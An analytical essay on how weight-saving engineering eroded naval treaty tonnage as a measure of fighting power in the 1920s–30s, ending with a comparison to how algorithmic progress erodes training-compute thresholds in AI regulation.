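The choice of power matters for the fleet totals as well. In a gun battle, each side's losses depend on how many enemy ships are still firing. Naval officers therefore worked out early in the twentieth century that a fleet's strength grows with the square of its numbers, as Hughes recounts. If each of N ships has firepower f and staying power s, the fleet's strength is

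N² × f × s.

A navy with a fixed total tonnage T can build N = T / D ships of displacement D. If firepower and staying power both rise in proportion to D, the fleet's strength is (T / D)² × D × D, which is T². Ship size cancels out, so total tonnage measures the fleet's strength exactly. If staying power rises only with the cube root of D, two 5,000-ton ships have about 1.6 times the strength of one 10,000-ton ship.

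This gives some support to Britain's preference for many small cruisers, but the formula assumes that every hit does damage. A small ship's guns may not pierce a larger ship's armour, and its own armour may not stop any shells. Hughes also warns that similar hits on similar ships did very different amounts of damage.

### Tonnage and the result of a battle

Political scientists still measure navies in tons. Crisher and Souva, in *Power at Sea*, add up the tonnage of each country's main warships from 1865 to 2011 and cite the Washington treaty as a precedent. They would rather include weapons, speed and armour, but think nobody could reduce these to one number for so many different ships. They caution that total tonnage does not show how well a navy would fight, or which of two navies with the same tonnage is better. *Power at sea 2.0* (2026) extends the data to 2025 and adds 20 variables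 so researchers can compare several measures of naval power.

Ships and weapons seem to matter more at sea than on land. *stephen biddle in security studies*, a notice from the war-studies institute SIWPS, summarises Biddle and Severini's analysis of 573 surface battles since 1649. The outcomes depended more on equipment than those of land battles did, but also on how well each side used it.

Savo Island is an exception to any rule that the side with more tonnage wins. By Severini and Biddle's count, the Allies had 84,810 tons of warships there, 86 per cent more than Japan's 45,640. The Allies also had newer ships, thicker armour and radar, but Japan sank four of their heavy cruisers and lost no ships.

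This count somewhat overstates the Allied advantage. Severini and Biddle list Chokai at 9,850 tons and four older Japanese cruisers at 7,100 each, close to what Japan declared. One of the four, Kako, was more than 900 tons overweight. If the other three were as far over, and Chokai was about 1,500 tons over, as reference works suggest, the Allied advantage falls to about 67 per cent.

Where the ships were mattered much more. The Allied commander had split his ships into three groups and taken his own cruiser, Australia, away to a conference. The Japanese squadron first met two cruisers and two destroyers, about 22,000 tons in all, and then three cruisers and two destroyers, about 32,000 tons. Even by declared tonnage, the Japanese squadron was twice as heavy as the first group and over 40 per cent heavier than the second. The third group was too far away to help.

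Severini and Biddle blame that division, as well as a confused chain of command and crews who had not learned to use radar or fight at night. For comparison, they cite the Battle of Cape Saint George in November 1943. Most of the technology was the same and the balance of forces was less favourable to the Americans, but the US Navy had retrained and reorganised. Five American destroyers attacked five Japanese ones at night, sank three and returned undamaged.

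## How fast did engineering erode the ton as a measure?

By the mid-1930s, a treaty ton was worth about 19 per cent more than in the mid-1920s because ships had lighter hulls and engines. The gain was roughly 1.8 per cent a year, which would double a ton's worth in about 40 years. The estimate ranges from 1.1 per cent a year under cautious assumptions to 2.8 per cent under generous ones.

These figures cover only the weight that engineers saved. They leave out the training, radar and command that mattered so much at Savo Island.

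### Engines and boilers

Converting Kingcome's figures for horsepower per ton into yearly rates requires estimating dates for his "modern" ships, because he did not give any. His modern large ship has the same 60 shp per ton as the King George V class battleships, designed in about 1936. His modern cruiser and destroyer could date from any year between about 1938 and 1945.

The battlecruiser Hood, a design of 1916, had 34 shp per ton. Output per ton therefore rose by a factor of 1.76 in 20 years, a compound gain of 2.9 per cent a year. The table shows the same calculation for the other ships.

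| Older design | Newer design | shp per ton | Years apart | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen Elizabeth, 1914 | Refit, about 1937 | 26 to 51 | 23 | 3.0% |
| Hood, 1916 | Modern large ship, about 1936 | 34 to 60 | 20 | 2.9% |
| Hawkins (large cruiser), 1915 | Modern cruiser, 1938–45 | 39 to 75 | 23–30 | 2.2–2.9% |
| D class (small cruiser), 1916 | Modern cruiser, 1938–45 | 48 to 75 | 22–29 | 1.6–2.0% |
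| V class (destroyer), 1916 | Modern destroyer, 1938–45 | 77 to 95 | 22–29 | 0.7–1.0% |

Destroyer machinery may have improved even less than the table suggests. The whole plant of a British R-class destroyer of 1915 weighed 395 tons and produced 27,000 shp, or 68 shp per ton. The plant of a Hunt-class escort destroyer of 1938–39 weighed 285 tons and produced 19,000 shp, or 67 shp per ton, though its smaller size probably lowered that figure.

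*Machinery Weights in Modern Warships*, a British naval engineering article from the treaty years, helps explain why. A capital ship carried spare pumps and other spare machinery in case of damage, and a cruiser carried some, but a destroyer had almost none and needed everything on board to reach full power. Its boilers were also already running close to their limit. Designers of large ships therefore had more weight left to remove.

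Brown also published figures for five British cruiser designs of the treaty years, and these track the change more closely. A Royal Museums Greenwich armour plan, *Australia (1927), Berwick (1926) ... Kent (1926)*, dates the Kent design to 1923–24. The dates of the other designs are approximate.

| Class | Design date | shp per ton | lb per shp | Tons for 80,000 shp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kent | 1924 | 43.7 | 51 | 1,830 |
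| Exeter | 1927 | 45.7 | 49 | 1,750 |
| Leander | 1930 | 47.8 | 47 | 1,675 |
| Arethusa | 1932 | 52.4 | 43 | 1,525 |
| Amphion | 1933 | 55.0 | 41 | 1,455 |

The gain was 2.6 per cent a year from Kent to Amphion: 1.5 per cent a year up to Leander, then nearly 5 per cent a year for the next three years. Amphion was a modified Leander with the same power, but with four large boilers instead of six smaller ones. *Machinery Weights in Modern Warships* lists larger boilers among the main ways to save weight, and notes that the reach of an oil flame limited their size. Larger boilers therefore could not keep producing gains of 5 per cent a year for long.

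Brown's figures for cruisers should not be combined with Kingcome's. Together, they make Kent look worse than the D class, a design eight years older, and Amphion look far worse than Kingcome's modern cruiser, probably because the two sets cover different machinery. *Machinery Weights in Modern Warships* implies that a cruiser's whole plant weighed between 46 and 50 pounds per shp. Kent's figure is 51, so Brown's cruiser figures probably cover the whole plant, while Kingcome counted only main engines and boilers. Each set can still be used separately, and both show an improvement of 2 to 3 per cent a year for most cruisers.

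The rate of improvement is less certain for American ships. The Omaha-class cruisers, designed in about 1918, had 43 pounds of machinery per shp. The U.S. Naval Institute writer put the light cruisers of 1929 at about 34 pounds, which would be an improvement of 2.1 per cent a year. But his estimate of the weight saved by halving a cruiser's power implied about 45 pounds per shp, which would mean that American machinery had not become any lighter for its power.

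### A gain that comes only once

Welding and stronger steel do not save weight at a steady yearly rate. A yard can replace a riveted seam with a welded one only once, and further savings require a better method. The measured and claimed savings, from 10 per cent on Seagull to 15 per cent on Taigei, are best treated as one-time reductions that apply only to the parts of the structure the yard changed.

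The date of the older ship also matters, because designers were already using D steel and aluminium in the 1920s. If a comparison starts in 1924, only part of the weight saved by these materials counts as progress over the next decade. Welding was almost entirely new to British warships, so nearly all of its saving came in the 1930s.

### The same cruiser, ten years later

Suppose a navy designs cruiser B in 1924 and again in 1934, with the same speed and limit of 10,000 treaty tons. The 1924 ship has 5,000 tons of hull, 2,000 of machinery, 700 of equipment and other items, and 2,300 of military load. It has 80,000 shp, like a Kent, so 1,830 tons of its machinery improve at the rates above, and the other 170 tons stay the same.

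The three cases make the following assumptions:

- **Low:** The yard welds half of the 3,500 tons of steel structure and saves 10 per cent on that half. The older ship already had all the useful D steel and aluminium. Machinery improves by 1.5 per cent a year, as it did from Kent to Leander.
- **Middle:** The yard welds 2,300 tons of mild steel and rivets the rest. It gains half of the savings estimated earlier for D steel and aluminium. The machinery matches Amphion's.
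- **High:** The yard saves 15 per cent on the whole structure and fits as much aluminium as it can. Machinery improves by 3 per cent a year.

| Tons saved | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel structure | 175 | 270 | 525 |
| Aluminium fittings | 0 | 60 | 180 |
| Machinery | 250 | 375 | 470 |
| Total | 425 | 705 | 1,175 |
| Share of displacement | 4% | 7% | 12% |
| Gain in military load | 18% | 31% | 51% |

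As before, the comparison is with the larger ship that the methods of 1924 would have needed for the same load and speed. If that ship displaces W tons, its hull weighs half of W. Its machinery grows with the two-thirds power of displacement. Equipment and military load together weigh 3,000 tons plus the tons saved, S. So

W = 0.5W + 2,000 × (W / 10,000)^(2/3) + 3,000 + S.

With S at 705 tons, W is about 11,900 tons, made up of 5,950 tons of hull, 2,245 of machinery and 3,705 of everything else. Each treaty ton of the 1934 design is therefore worth 1.19 tons of the 1924 one. The simpler multiplier of 3.3 used earlier would give 1.24 tons.

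| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tons per treaty ton after ten years | 1.12 | 1.19 | 1.32 |
| Gain per year | 1.1% | 1.8% | 2.8% |
| Doubling time | 64 years | 40 years | 25 years |

The doubling times make these rates easier to compare with others, but they are not forecasts. Even if cruiser B's machinery weighed nothing and its hull had every saving in the high case, a treaty ton would be worth only about 1.7 old tons. By 1934 nobody knew how to build a hull at half the weight. To double a treaty ton's worth, engineers would have needed another invention as useful as welding.

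### Savings counted twice

Adding up separate forecasts gives a much larger number. In 1929 the U.S. Naval Institute writer forecast savings from welding, stronger steel and finer design that add up to 1,300 to 1,400 tons. He also forecast that machinery weight would fall from 34 pounds per horsepower to between 20 and 25, which would save another 320 to 500 tons at 80,000 shp, for a total of 1,620 to 1,900 tons. If navies had achieved all of it in ten years, a treaty ton would have gained about 4 per cent a year.

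But these savings overlap. The machinery forecast depended on full use of welding and light alloys, and the other two forecasts also covered parts of the machinery, so the saving from a single lighter casting could be counted three times.

The risk of the same mistake is smaller with British figures. Kingcome recalled that in the early 1930s designers gave the gear cases aluminium covers and sheet-steel sumps. Horsepower per ton already includes the weight this saved, so the aluminium row in the table above counts only fittings in the hull.

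### Low weight and high weight

A ton taken from the engine room cannot always go into a gun turret, because a top-heavy ship may capsize. Suppose the machinery's centre of gravity is 12 feet above the keel, an armour belt's is at 20 feet and a turret's is at 40. These heights are rough guesses for a cruiser of this size. Moving 375 tons from the machinery to the belt raises the whole ship's centre of gravity by

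375 × 8 / 10,000 = 0.3 feet.

Moving the weight to the turrets raises the ship's centre of gravity by just over a foot. A cruiser might have only three or four feet between its centre of gravity and the height at which it would no longer float upright, so the move would use up about 30 per cent of that margin. The designer could make the ship wider, but a wider hull weighs more and needs more power.

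The hull savings help to offset this. Welded decks and aluminium fittings save weight higher in the ship, where designers can replace it with little harm to stability. Stability therefore limits where the 705 tons can go more than it reduces the total. A navy could use nearly all of that weight for thicker belts, but heavier turrets would require a wider hull, which would take up some of it.

### Equipment that used up the savings

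A ship of 1934 also had to carry equipment that a ship of 1924 did not. *Show New Cruisers Well Protected*, an American newspaper report from soon after the 1930 treaty, noted that the first 8-inch-gun cruisers had four 5-inch anti-aircraft guns each and the next group had eight. The last cruisers were also to have more anti-aircraft machine guns.

Ships already in service gained weight in the same way. The Kent-class ships started at about 9,800 tons each. According to *Allied Warships*, changes shortly before the Second World War brought them to 10,300 tons, and wartime additions brought them to 10,900. The total gain of some 1,100 tons was nearly as much as the saving in the high case. Some of the added weight was armour, which is part of the military load.

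According to Navypedia's *Pensacola heavy cruisers*, the US Navy had increased the cruiser Pensacola's 5-inch anti-aircraft guns from four to eight by 1945 and added seven four-barrelled 40 mm mounts, many smaller guns and several radars. It had also removed the torpedo tubes and one of the two catapults.

Whether to subtract such equipment depends on what the treaty ton is supposed to measure. Anti-aircraft guns make a ship stronger against aircraft but add little in a gun battle with another cruiser. If new equipment of this kind took 125 of the 705 tons, which is a guess, subtracting it would lower the middle case from 1.8 to 1.5 per cent a year.

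### Lighter but less durable

Engineers can also raise horsepower per ton by accepting machinery that wears out sooner. Kingcome reported that the Royal Navy built steam gunboats during the Second World War with 49 tons of machinery for 8,000 shp. That is 163 shp per ton, about twice the figure for an ordinary destroyer. The designers had left out standby machinery and accepted a shorter life, so including a gunboat in the first table would give a false impression of decades of progress.

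*Machinery Weights in Modern Warships* warned that, in comparisons of this kind, a ship that seemed to have a marked advantage in one respect probably had a less obvious weakness elsewhere. It gave the example of destroyer boilers, which burned 30 to 40 per cent more oil per square foot of heating surface than a cruiser's. This saved only about a pound per shp, or 2 per cent of the machinery weight, and the boilers were markedly less reliable and did not last as long.

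Propeller speed can also distort the figures for horsepower per ton. About 40 per cent of machinery weight depends directly on how fast the propellers turn, since faster shafts and gears can be lighter. But a propeller that turns too fast wastes power, so some of the extra horsepower per ton may not help drive the ship.

The American New Orleans class gave up some protection against damage. History of War's *New Orleans Class Cruisers* says that designers shortened the machinery space partly by abandoning the unit system, in which boiler rooms and engine rooms alternate so that one hit is less likely to stop the ship. *New Orleans-class cruiser* adds that the armour belt was shorter than before, which allowed designers to make it 5 inches thick. A comparison of belt thickness alone would show this improvement but not the loss of the unit system.

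The evidence is also biased by which ships people wrote about. Kingcome was reviewing his own profession's work, and he gave no weight figure for Acheron's troublesome high-pressure plant. The low case allows for some of this bias by using the slow progress from Kent to Leander.

Designers could misjudge a ship's weight by as much as ten years of progress would save. According to *Show New Cruisers Well Protected*, the first eight American treaty cruisers, which came out well under the limit, could have had as much protection as the last ten if their designers had known more. The estimate for cruiser B therefore uses hull and machinery weights rather than the armour of finished ships.

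### What moves the answer most

The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the rest of the middle case alone.

| Change | Gain per year |
|---|---|
| None (middle case) | 1.8% |
| Machinery at its low or high value | 1.5% or 2.0% |
| Hull and fittings at their low or high values | 1.4% or 2.6% |
| 125 tons lost to new equipment | 1.5% |
| Count only the share of displacement saved | 0.7% |
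| Count only the growth in military load | 2.7% |

The rate depends most on what is counted. The figures in the last two rows all come from the same 705 tons, yet one rate is almost four times the other. The share of displacement gives too low a rate because it leaves out the larger ship that old methods would have needed. Military load gives too high a rate for the whole ship, because a cruiser with 31 per cent more guns and armour has no more speed or range than before. Old tons per treaty ton gives a rate between the two and compares complete ships of equal speed, so 1.8 per cent is the best single figure.

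Among the engineering assumptions, those about the hull affect the result more than those about the machinery. They are uncertain mainly because they depend on how much of the ship a yard was willing to weld. The low or middle case is more realistic for Britain, where designers distrusted welds in D steel. A German or Dutch yard could come closer to the high case, at some risk of cracks.

### Over the life of the treaties

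The limits on total tonnage lasted about fourteen years, from 1922 to 1936. At the rates above, the newest ships gained between 16 and 47 per cent per treaty ton in that time, with 28 per cent in the middle case. A limit on the size of each ship therefore lost a noticeable part, but not most, of its meaning before it expired.

Fleet totals lost their value as a measure of fighting power more slowly, because a warship served for about 20 years and a navy could replace only a few each year. Suppose a navy replaces one-twentieth of its tonnage every year, starting in 1922 with ships that all count as 1.00. After fourteen years, 30 per cent of the tonnage is still old, and the gain in the rest ranges from almost none in the earliest replacements to the full amount in the latest.

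| Gain per treaty ton after fourteen years | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest ship | 16% | 28% | 47% |
| Average of the whole fleet | 6% | 9% | 15% |

Refits spread the gains faster than this. The new machinery in the battleship Queen Elizabeth saved 1,510 tons, about 5 per cent of the ship's displacement, without using any of Britain's allowance for new ships.

Over 20 years the middle rate would give 42 per cent, which is too high because the savings from welding would not repeat. If machinery kept improving at 2.6 per cent a year and yards also learned to weld D steel, cruiser B would save about 1,175 tons by 1944, the same total the high case reaches in ten years. A new cruiser would then be worth about a third more per ton than one at the end of its service.

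Exceeding the tonnage limit added fighting power much faster than engineering did. The cruiser Admiral Hipper was 40 per cent over its declared tonnage. In the middle case, engineers would have needed about 19 years to get 40 per cent more fighting power from each treaty ton.

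## Did the limits themselves speed up the engineering?

The treaties led navies to adopt weight-saving methods sooner, but did little to produce the inventions themselves. Engineers had developed most of the methods either before 1922 or for power stations, airships and merchant ships, which the treaties did not limit. In Britain, the limits probably brought welding into large hulls about five years sooner than would otherwise have happened. The treaties may also have slowed progress, because navies built fewer ships on which to try new methods.

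Economic historians do not seem to have studied the question quantitatively, so the evidence comes mainly from engineers of the time and from naval historians.

### The price of a saved ton

Without a limit, a navy that wanted more guns could buy a bigger ship. By the multiplier worked out earlier, taking a ton out of the hull made a ship of the same fighting power about 3.3 tons smaller. A Kent-class cruiser cost roughly £2 million, or £200 a ton, so the saved ton was worth about £660, and probably less, because hull steel costs less per ton than guns. A method that saved weight at £1,000 a ton would not have been worth using, because the bigger ship was cheaper.

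A navy already building to the treaty limit could not buy the bigger ship at any price, so the £1,000 method became worth considering. The limits should therefore have mattered most for expensive methods, such as light alloys and very light diesels. Welding cost about the same as riveting by the 1930s, so yards had a reason to adopt it even without the limits.

In Britain the government cut spending instead of moving money from buying ships into research, as it might have done under a limit on numbers. According to Kingcome, conditions in 1922 were "most unfavourable for progress" because Parliament had reduced the navy's funds and the engineer-in-chief's department had lost much of its staff.

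### Where the methods came from

| Method | Origin | Early use in treaty warships |
|---|---|---|
| Arc welding | British patent of 1865; coated electrodes from 1907 | German and American cruisers of the late 1920s |
| Strong aluminium alloys | Airships | American and British cruisers of the 1920s |
| Higher steam pressure | Power stations | Acheron, 1931 |
| Double-acting diesel | MAN, from 1909, for battleships | Deutschland, 1933 |
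| D steel | Colville, 1920s | British cruisers of the 1920s |

Only D steel might owe its invention to the treaties, and it improved on a high-tensile steel that navies had used since 1895.

Welding was already well advanced. In 1918 the builders of a barge at Richborough in Kent claimed that it saved 20 to 25 per cent in time and materials. Lloyd's Register, which sets standards for merchant ships, issued its first rules for welded ships in 1920. Brown also quotes a 1919 list by Gard, a naval constructor, of what shipyards still needed: designers who understood welding, a way to detect bad welds, much more electric power and more electrodes. Gard expected the all-welded ship to arrive slowly, and most of the obstacles he listed had nothing to do with how much a navy wanted to save weight.

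Steam pressures and temperatures in warships followed practice on land. According to Kingcome's figures, British warships in 1928 used steam at 300 pounds per square inch and 625°F, while the average land plant used 330 pounds and 720°F and the most advanced used 620 pounds and 840°F. Germany tried its very high-pressure boilers in merchant ships, beginning with Uckermark in 1932.

Machinery had also been getting lighter before any treaty. The battlecruiser Hood, designed in 1916, had 31 per cent more horsepower per ton of engines and boilers than the Queen Elizabeths of 1914. Much of that gain came from a single change, to small-tube boilers and geared turbines, so later two-year periods would not necessarily have matched it. But the war had given engineers enough reason to make that change without a treaty.

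### What the treaties changed

The best evidence that the limits mattered is Kingcome's recollection that, after the Washington Treaty, the navy put saving weight above even technical efficiency. Two results were the curved boiler tubes that let ships carry fewer spares and the choice of equipment for recovering waste heat from the boilers.

The navy chose to use its boilers' waste heat to warm the air for the fire rather than the boiler water, mainly because air preheaters weighed less than economisers.

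| Modern capital-ship boiler | With air preheater | With economiser |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 80% | 85% |
| Water evaporated per hour, per pound of boiler | 1.74 lb | 1.24 lb |

The boiler with the economiser wasted less fuel but made 29 per cent less steam for its weight, although the comparison may leave out the preheater's weight. Kingcome thought the navy would probably have tried lighter economisers in the late 1930s if war had not been approaching. The emphasis on weight thus sped up some improvements and delayed others.

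American designers described the same pressure. According to an October article for the U.S. Naval Institute (1928), only money had limited the size of earlier warships, but designers now had to use every modern method of saving weight to make the best 10,000-ton cruiser. The article's examples came from outside the navy: welded bridges and buildings, airship alloys, and small, light refrigerating machinery.

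By 1934 the idea was familiar enough to appear in passing in an article on merchant ships in the American trade magazine Marine Review (copy held by Maritime History of the Great Lakes). The article said that the treaties mainly limited quantities, and that "an intensive qualitative development" had followed. As a result, it argued, a navy could no longer make a fairly satisfactory cruiser by putting a few guns on a fast liner. The article shows what people in the industry believed, but offers little evidence that the treaties caused this development.

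The February 1937 article on riveting and welding in the U.S. Naval Institute's Proceedings is stronger evidence, because its writer disliked the result. The writer called the treaties' premium on weight "a powerful influence" on the spread of welding, and dated the rapid growth to the previous five years. That growth began a decade after the Washington treaty, but soon after the London treaty of 1930 limited total cruiser and destroyer tonnage, which may have added to the pressure. Welding had also improved by then, and the two causes cannot be separated by dates alone.

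### Why yards were slow

Brown finds it surprising that navies welded so little in the 1920s, given the emphasis on saving weight. He says that warship builders hardly used welding anywhere and that the Royal Navy's builders did not use it at all. This is slightly too strong, since he also mentions some welding in Oberon, Britain's first submarine after the war. American yards welded parts of the cruiser Pensacola, though no navy was close to building an all-welded cruiser.

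Brown puts part of the blame on the depression, conservative shipbuilders and owners, and demarcation rules, which reserved each job in a yard for a particular trade. Welding was new, so yards had to settle who would do it. At Chatham Dockyard, shipwrights did the first welding, and the dockyard later recruited unskilled men and gave them a little training. Johnman and Murphy (2004), in *Welding and the British shipbuilding industry*, call welding "a major constraint" on the industry.

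Accounts of the resistance differ. Goodall's wartime diaries are full of complaints about reactionary shipyard managers, but Sherwin, the Chatham constructor, told Brown there had been very few opponents. The work went slowly because of many small problems, and Chatham had to make some of its own electrodes. Both men may be right, since Sherwin was describing a naval dockyard and Goodall mostly commercial yards.

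Some of the caution about welding was older than the treaties. In its March issue, Marine Review (1919) divided shipbuilders into a few who considered the rivet sacred, a few who dreamed of ships without rivets, and a great majority too busy to develop new methods. The same issue reported that British experience ruled out arc welding on high-tensile or galvanised steel, and on mild steel more than about 0.6 inch thick. The writer had heard of no such limits in America. The Washington treaty then gave the Royal Navy a reason to use more high-tensile steel, which its yards could not weld.

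U.S. Naval Institute (1929) blamed "a certain excess of conservatism" for the limited use of welding in American warships. American industry already welded extensively, and the navy already had welded turbine casings in service. According to Kreutzberg's report of his talk, Owens, of Newport News, argued that a private yard could not profitably build an all-welded ship while so much was unknown. Early in his career, butt welds had often failed hours after the work was finished. He wanted Congress to pay for welding one of the navy's 15 new cruisers, or at least a smaller vessel, because every American shipbuilder would benefit from the results.

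Merchant shipbuilders built some all-welded ships. TIME's *Welded Steamer* describes the American cargo ship Carolinian, whose builders estimated that welding had saved 25 per cent of the construction cost and 20 per cent of the weight. The weight estimate is probably optimistic, since it is twice the saving the Royal Navy measured on Seagull's structure. An American paper excerpted by Maritime History of the Great Lakes also described welding as a serious competitor to riveting in some merchant ships, on both cost and weight. No treaty limited these ships, but a lighter hull could carry more cargo.

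### Fewer ships to learn from

The 1928 article also described how the lack of new ships held back welding. Designers did not yet trust it for a ship's main girders, but they could use it where only local strength mattered. If those welds lasted at sea, the next ship could have more welding. Progress of this kind needed a steady supply of new ships, but since 1922 the United States had laid down only eight cruisers and three submarines, and none of the cruisers was complete. Yards had closed and skilled workers had left, and three contractors shared a drawing office in Philadelphia because they could not each find enough draughtsmen.

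The treaty was only partly responsible. The article argued for a building programme that Congress had failed to pass, so it may have stressed the damage to support that case. The United States had built no new destroyers for ten years, but the Washington treaty did not limit their total. Since the war, France had built or started building 44 destroyers and leaders, Japan 51 and Italy 28. The Americans still had 274 first-line destroyers, most of them from wartime programmes, and little political reason to pay for more.

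Testing ashore could partly replace experience at sea. British boilers improved more than turbines or gears did, although the weight of all three counted towards the treaty limits. By Kingcome's figures, a modern capital-ship boiler weighed 47 per cent less than one of Nelson's for the same steam output, while a modern cruiser's turbines and gears each weighed about 20 per cent less than a Kent's for the same power. Kingcome attributed the progress in boilers to full-scale tests at the makers' works and research at the navy's fuel station. The navy had no comparable place to test turbines such as Acheron's. The figures come from different types of ship, but they suggest that test facilities mattered at least as much as the pressure to save weight.

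### The clause about bases

Article XIX of the Washington treaty, which had nothing to do with tonnage, may have encouraged American high-pressure steam. It stopped the United States from strengthening its bases in the western Pacific. In *Agents of Innovation* (2009), a U.S. Naval Institute interview about his book, the military historian John Kuehn argues that this clause led the navy to plan a fleet that could cross the ocean with little help from bases on land. He connects the clause with the navy's work on floating dry docks, and rejects the older view that the treaty was uniformly bad for innovation.

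Bowen wanted high-pressure steam mainly for range, and a navy without well-defended bases needed more range. Kuehn's examples do not include steam machinery, so the link between bases and steam is an inference, but it explains the American choice better than the tonnage limit, which did not count fuel.

In a review of Kuehn's *Agents of Innovation*, Pearlman (2010) says Kuehn proves "hands down" that the treaty left the US Navy stronger by 1941. That conclusion is about how the navy designed and planned its fleet, so it does not settle whether the treaty made hulls or engines lighter.

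### Why Germany went first

Germany adopted welding earlier and more widely than the other large navies. In September 1927 a London newspaper reported that the new 6,000-ton cruisers Königsberg and Karlsruhe had hulls of a secret special steel, electrically welded instead of riveted. The report, held in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, uses the phrase "wonder ships" and should be read with caution, but its date puts German welding several years ahead of Britain's.

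One reason was the low limit on each ship, since holding a battleship's replacement to 10,000 tons made every saved ton valuable. The limit on numbers may have mattered just as much. The Treaty of Versailles allowed Germany six armoured ships and six light cruisers in service, so the navy could not buy two cheaper ships in place of one Deutschland. The American writer of 1929 thought the navy had built the most powerful ship it could within the limit "regardless of expense".

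Saving weight was expensive. A 1931 report in Papers Past put the cost of a pocket battleship at £4 million, about twice that of a British Kent-class cruiser. Welding, better steel and light alloys saved 550 tons. If only a quarter of the extra £2 million paid for that saving, which is a guess, each ton saved cost about £900. Saving a ton would have been worth only £660 to a navy free to build a bigger ship. The same report claimed that Germany's 6,000-ton cruisers cost far more than Britain's 10,000-ton ones.

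Germany also accepted technical risk, and later had to repair burst welds and cracked engine mountings in the Deutschland. It did make some effort to learn first, by welding a 46-foot hull to study the stresses. Owens showed a photograph of this hull, whose bow and stern had lifted off the blocks as the welds shrank.

But Germany's tight limits can't be the whole explanation. Germany put its most ambitious steam plants into ships such as Admiral Hipper, which was 40 per cent over its declared tonnage. The Netherlands, which no naval treaty limited, built the all-welded cruiser De Ruyter. German industry also had long experience with diesels, and the German navy was replacing almost its entire fleet, so it had less reason to keep old building methods.

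### After the limits lapsed

Yards welded more after the treaties ended, although the 1937 writer had hoped they would go back to rivets. This suggests that the limits were not the main reason to weld.

The war gave them a different reason to weld, because they needed to build quickly. Britain designed its Loch-class frigates with a simple welded structure so that bridge builders could make most of it away from the shipyards. The ships took more hours of labour than similar riveted ones, but the navy got them sooner. Most existing yards could not stop work to change their layout for welding, but Samuel White's owners could do so at Cowes because bombing had wrecked the yard and they had to rebuild it anyway.

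The treaties may still have been important in the 1930s. By 1939 British yards had welders, electrodes and ten years of practice, partly because of the treaties, and they kept all of these after the limits ended. Cammell Laird and Chatham were welding large parts of cruisers between 1931 and 1933, while Swan Hunter did not build welded tankers until the late 1930s. Welding in British warships was therefore about five years ahead of welding in British merchant ships, and the treaties are the most likely reason.

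Without those five years, a British cruiser designed in 1934 might have had almost no welding. In the middle case for cruiser B, losing the welding would remove 230 of the 705 tons saved. Each treaty ton would then have been worth 1.13 old tons after ten years instead of 1.19, a yearly gain of 1.2 per cent instead of 1.8. So the treaties could have caused up to a third of the erosion through welding alone.

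## How fast do better algorithms erode training compute as a measure?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train an AI model. Regulators use it as a stand-in for the model's ability, much as the naval treaties used tonnage as a stand-in for fighting power. The measure erodes for a similar reason, since better training methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations.

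Better algorithms erode training compute as a measure far faster than weight-saving technology eroded tonnage. By the best-known estimate, the compute needed for a given ability falls to about a third each year, while the fighting power of a treaty ton rose by only about 1.8 per cent a year. Measured by doubling times, compute erodes about 60 times as fast. Most published estimates put the yearly gain from algorithms between 1.6-fold and 60-fold, partly because they measure different things, but even a 1.6-fold gain is about 25 times the naval rate on the same basis.

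### What regulators count

A language model, the kind of AI model behind chatbots, contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, computers feed it text in short pieces called tokens and adjust the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece. This takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so

C = 6 × N × D,

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. One operation is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training text takes about 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations.

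Training compute is a convenient measure for regulators because training a large model takes big, power-hungry data centres that are hard to hide (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Governments can also restrict who buys the advanced chips, and a threshold set as a number of operations is easy to write into a rule. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), and places extra duties on its developer.

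Among models released around the same time, training compute is a good guide to which are the most able. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Compute accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of the top models' performance. By the paper's formula, ten times the compute raises a score of 50 per cent to about 69 per cent.

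### One model, two years later

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by choosing a score on some test and comparing how much compute developers needed to reach it at two dates. The naval estimate was made the same way, by working out how large a ship built with the old methods would have had to be to match a new one. Most estimates of algorithmic efficiency also include gains from better training data, so the word "algorithmic" is used loosely here.

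Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, and efficiency then triples every year. A competitor could match the model with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP after one year and with 1.1 × 10^24, a ninth of the original, after two. The competitor's model would be well under a limit of 10^25 FLOP, despite being as capable as the model that reached it. At the naval rate, a navy would still have needed a ship of about 9,650 tons to match a 10,000-ton cruiser two years later.

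| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed to match the model after two years | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57 times | 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 41% |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 11% |
| 10 times | 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP | 1% |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP | 0.03% |

### From 3 to 60 times a year

The figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a statistical model to more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, so efficiency grew 2.8-fold a year. The 95 per cent interval was 5 to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. The published version gives a much wider 90 per cent interval of 2 to 22 months, or 64-fold to 1.5-fold a year. The paper covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model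 learns from general text.

Barnett's *The Closing Window* (August 2026) gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year for algorithmic progress. The upper end comes from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025). Barnett also cites *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026) by Anson Ho, lead author of the 2024 paper. Ho's best guess there is 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. Barnett's range therefore spans several central estimates but leaves out the uncertainty around each.

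Scher used models from 2023 to 2025 and their scores on an index of ten tests. For each of a series of score levels, Scher took every model that reached the level with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. In the median fit, the compute needed to reach a given score fell 16-fold a year. A weighted average gave 57-fold, rounded to 60 in the paper's title.

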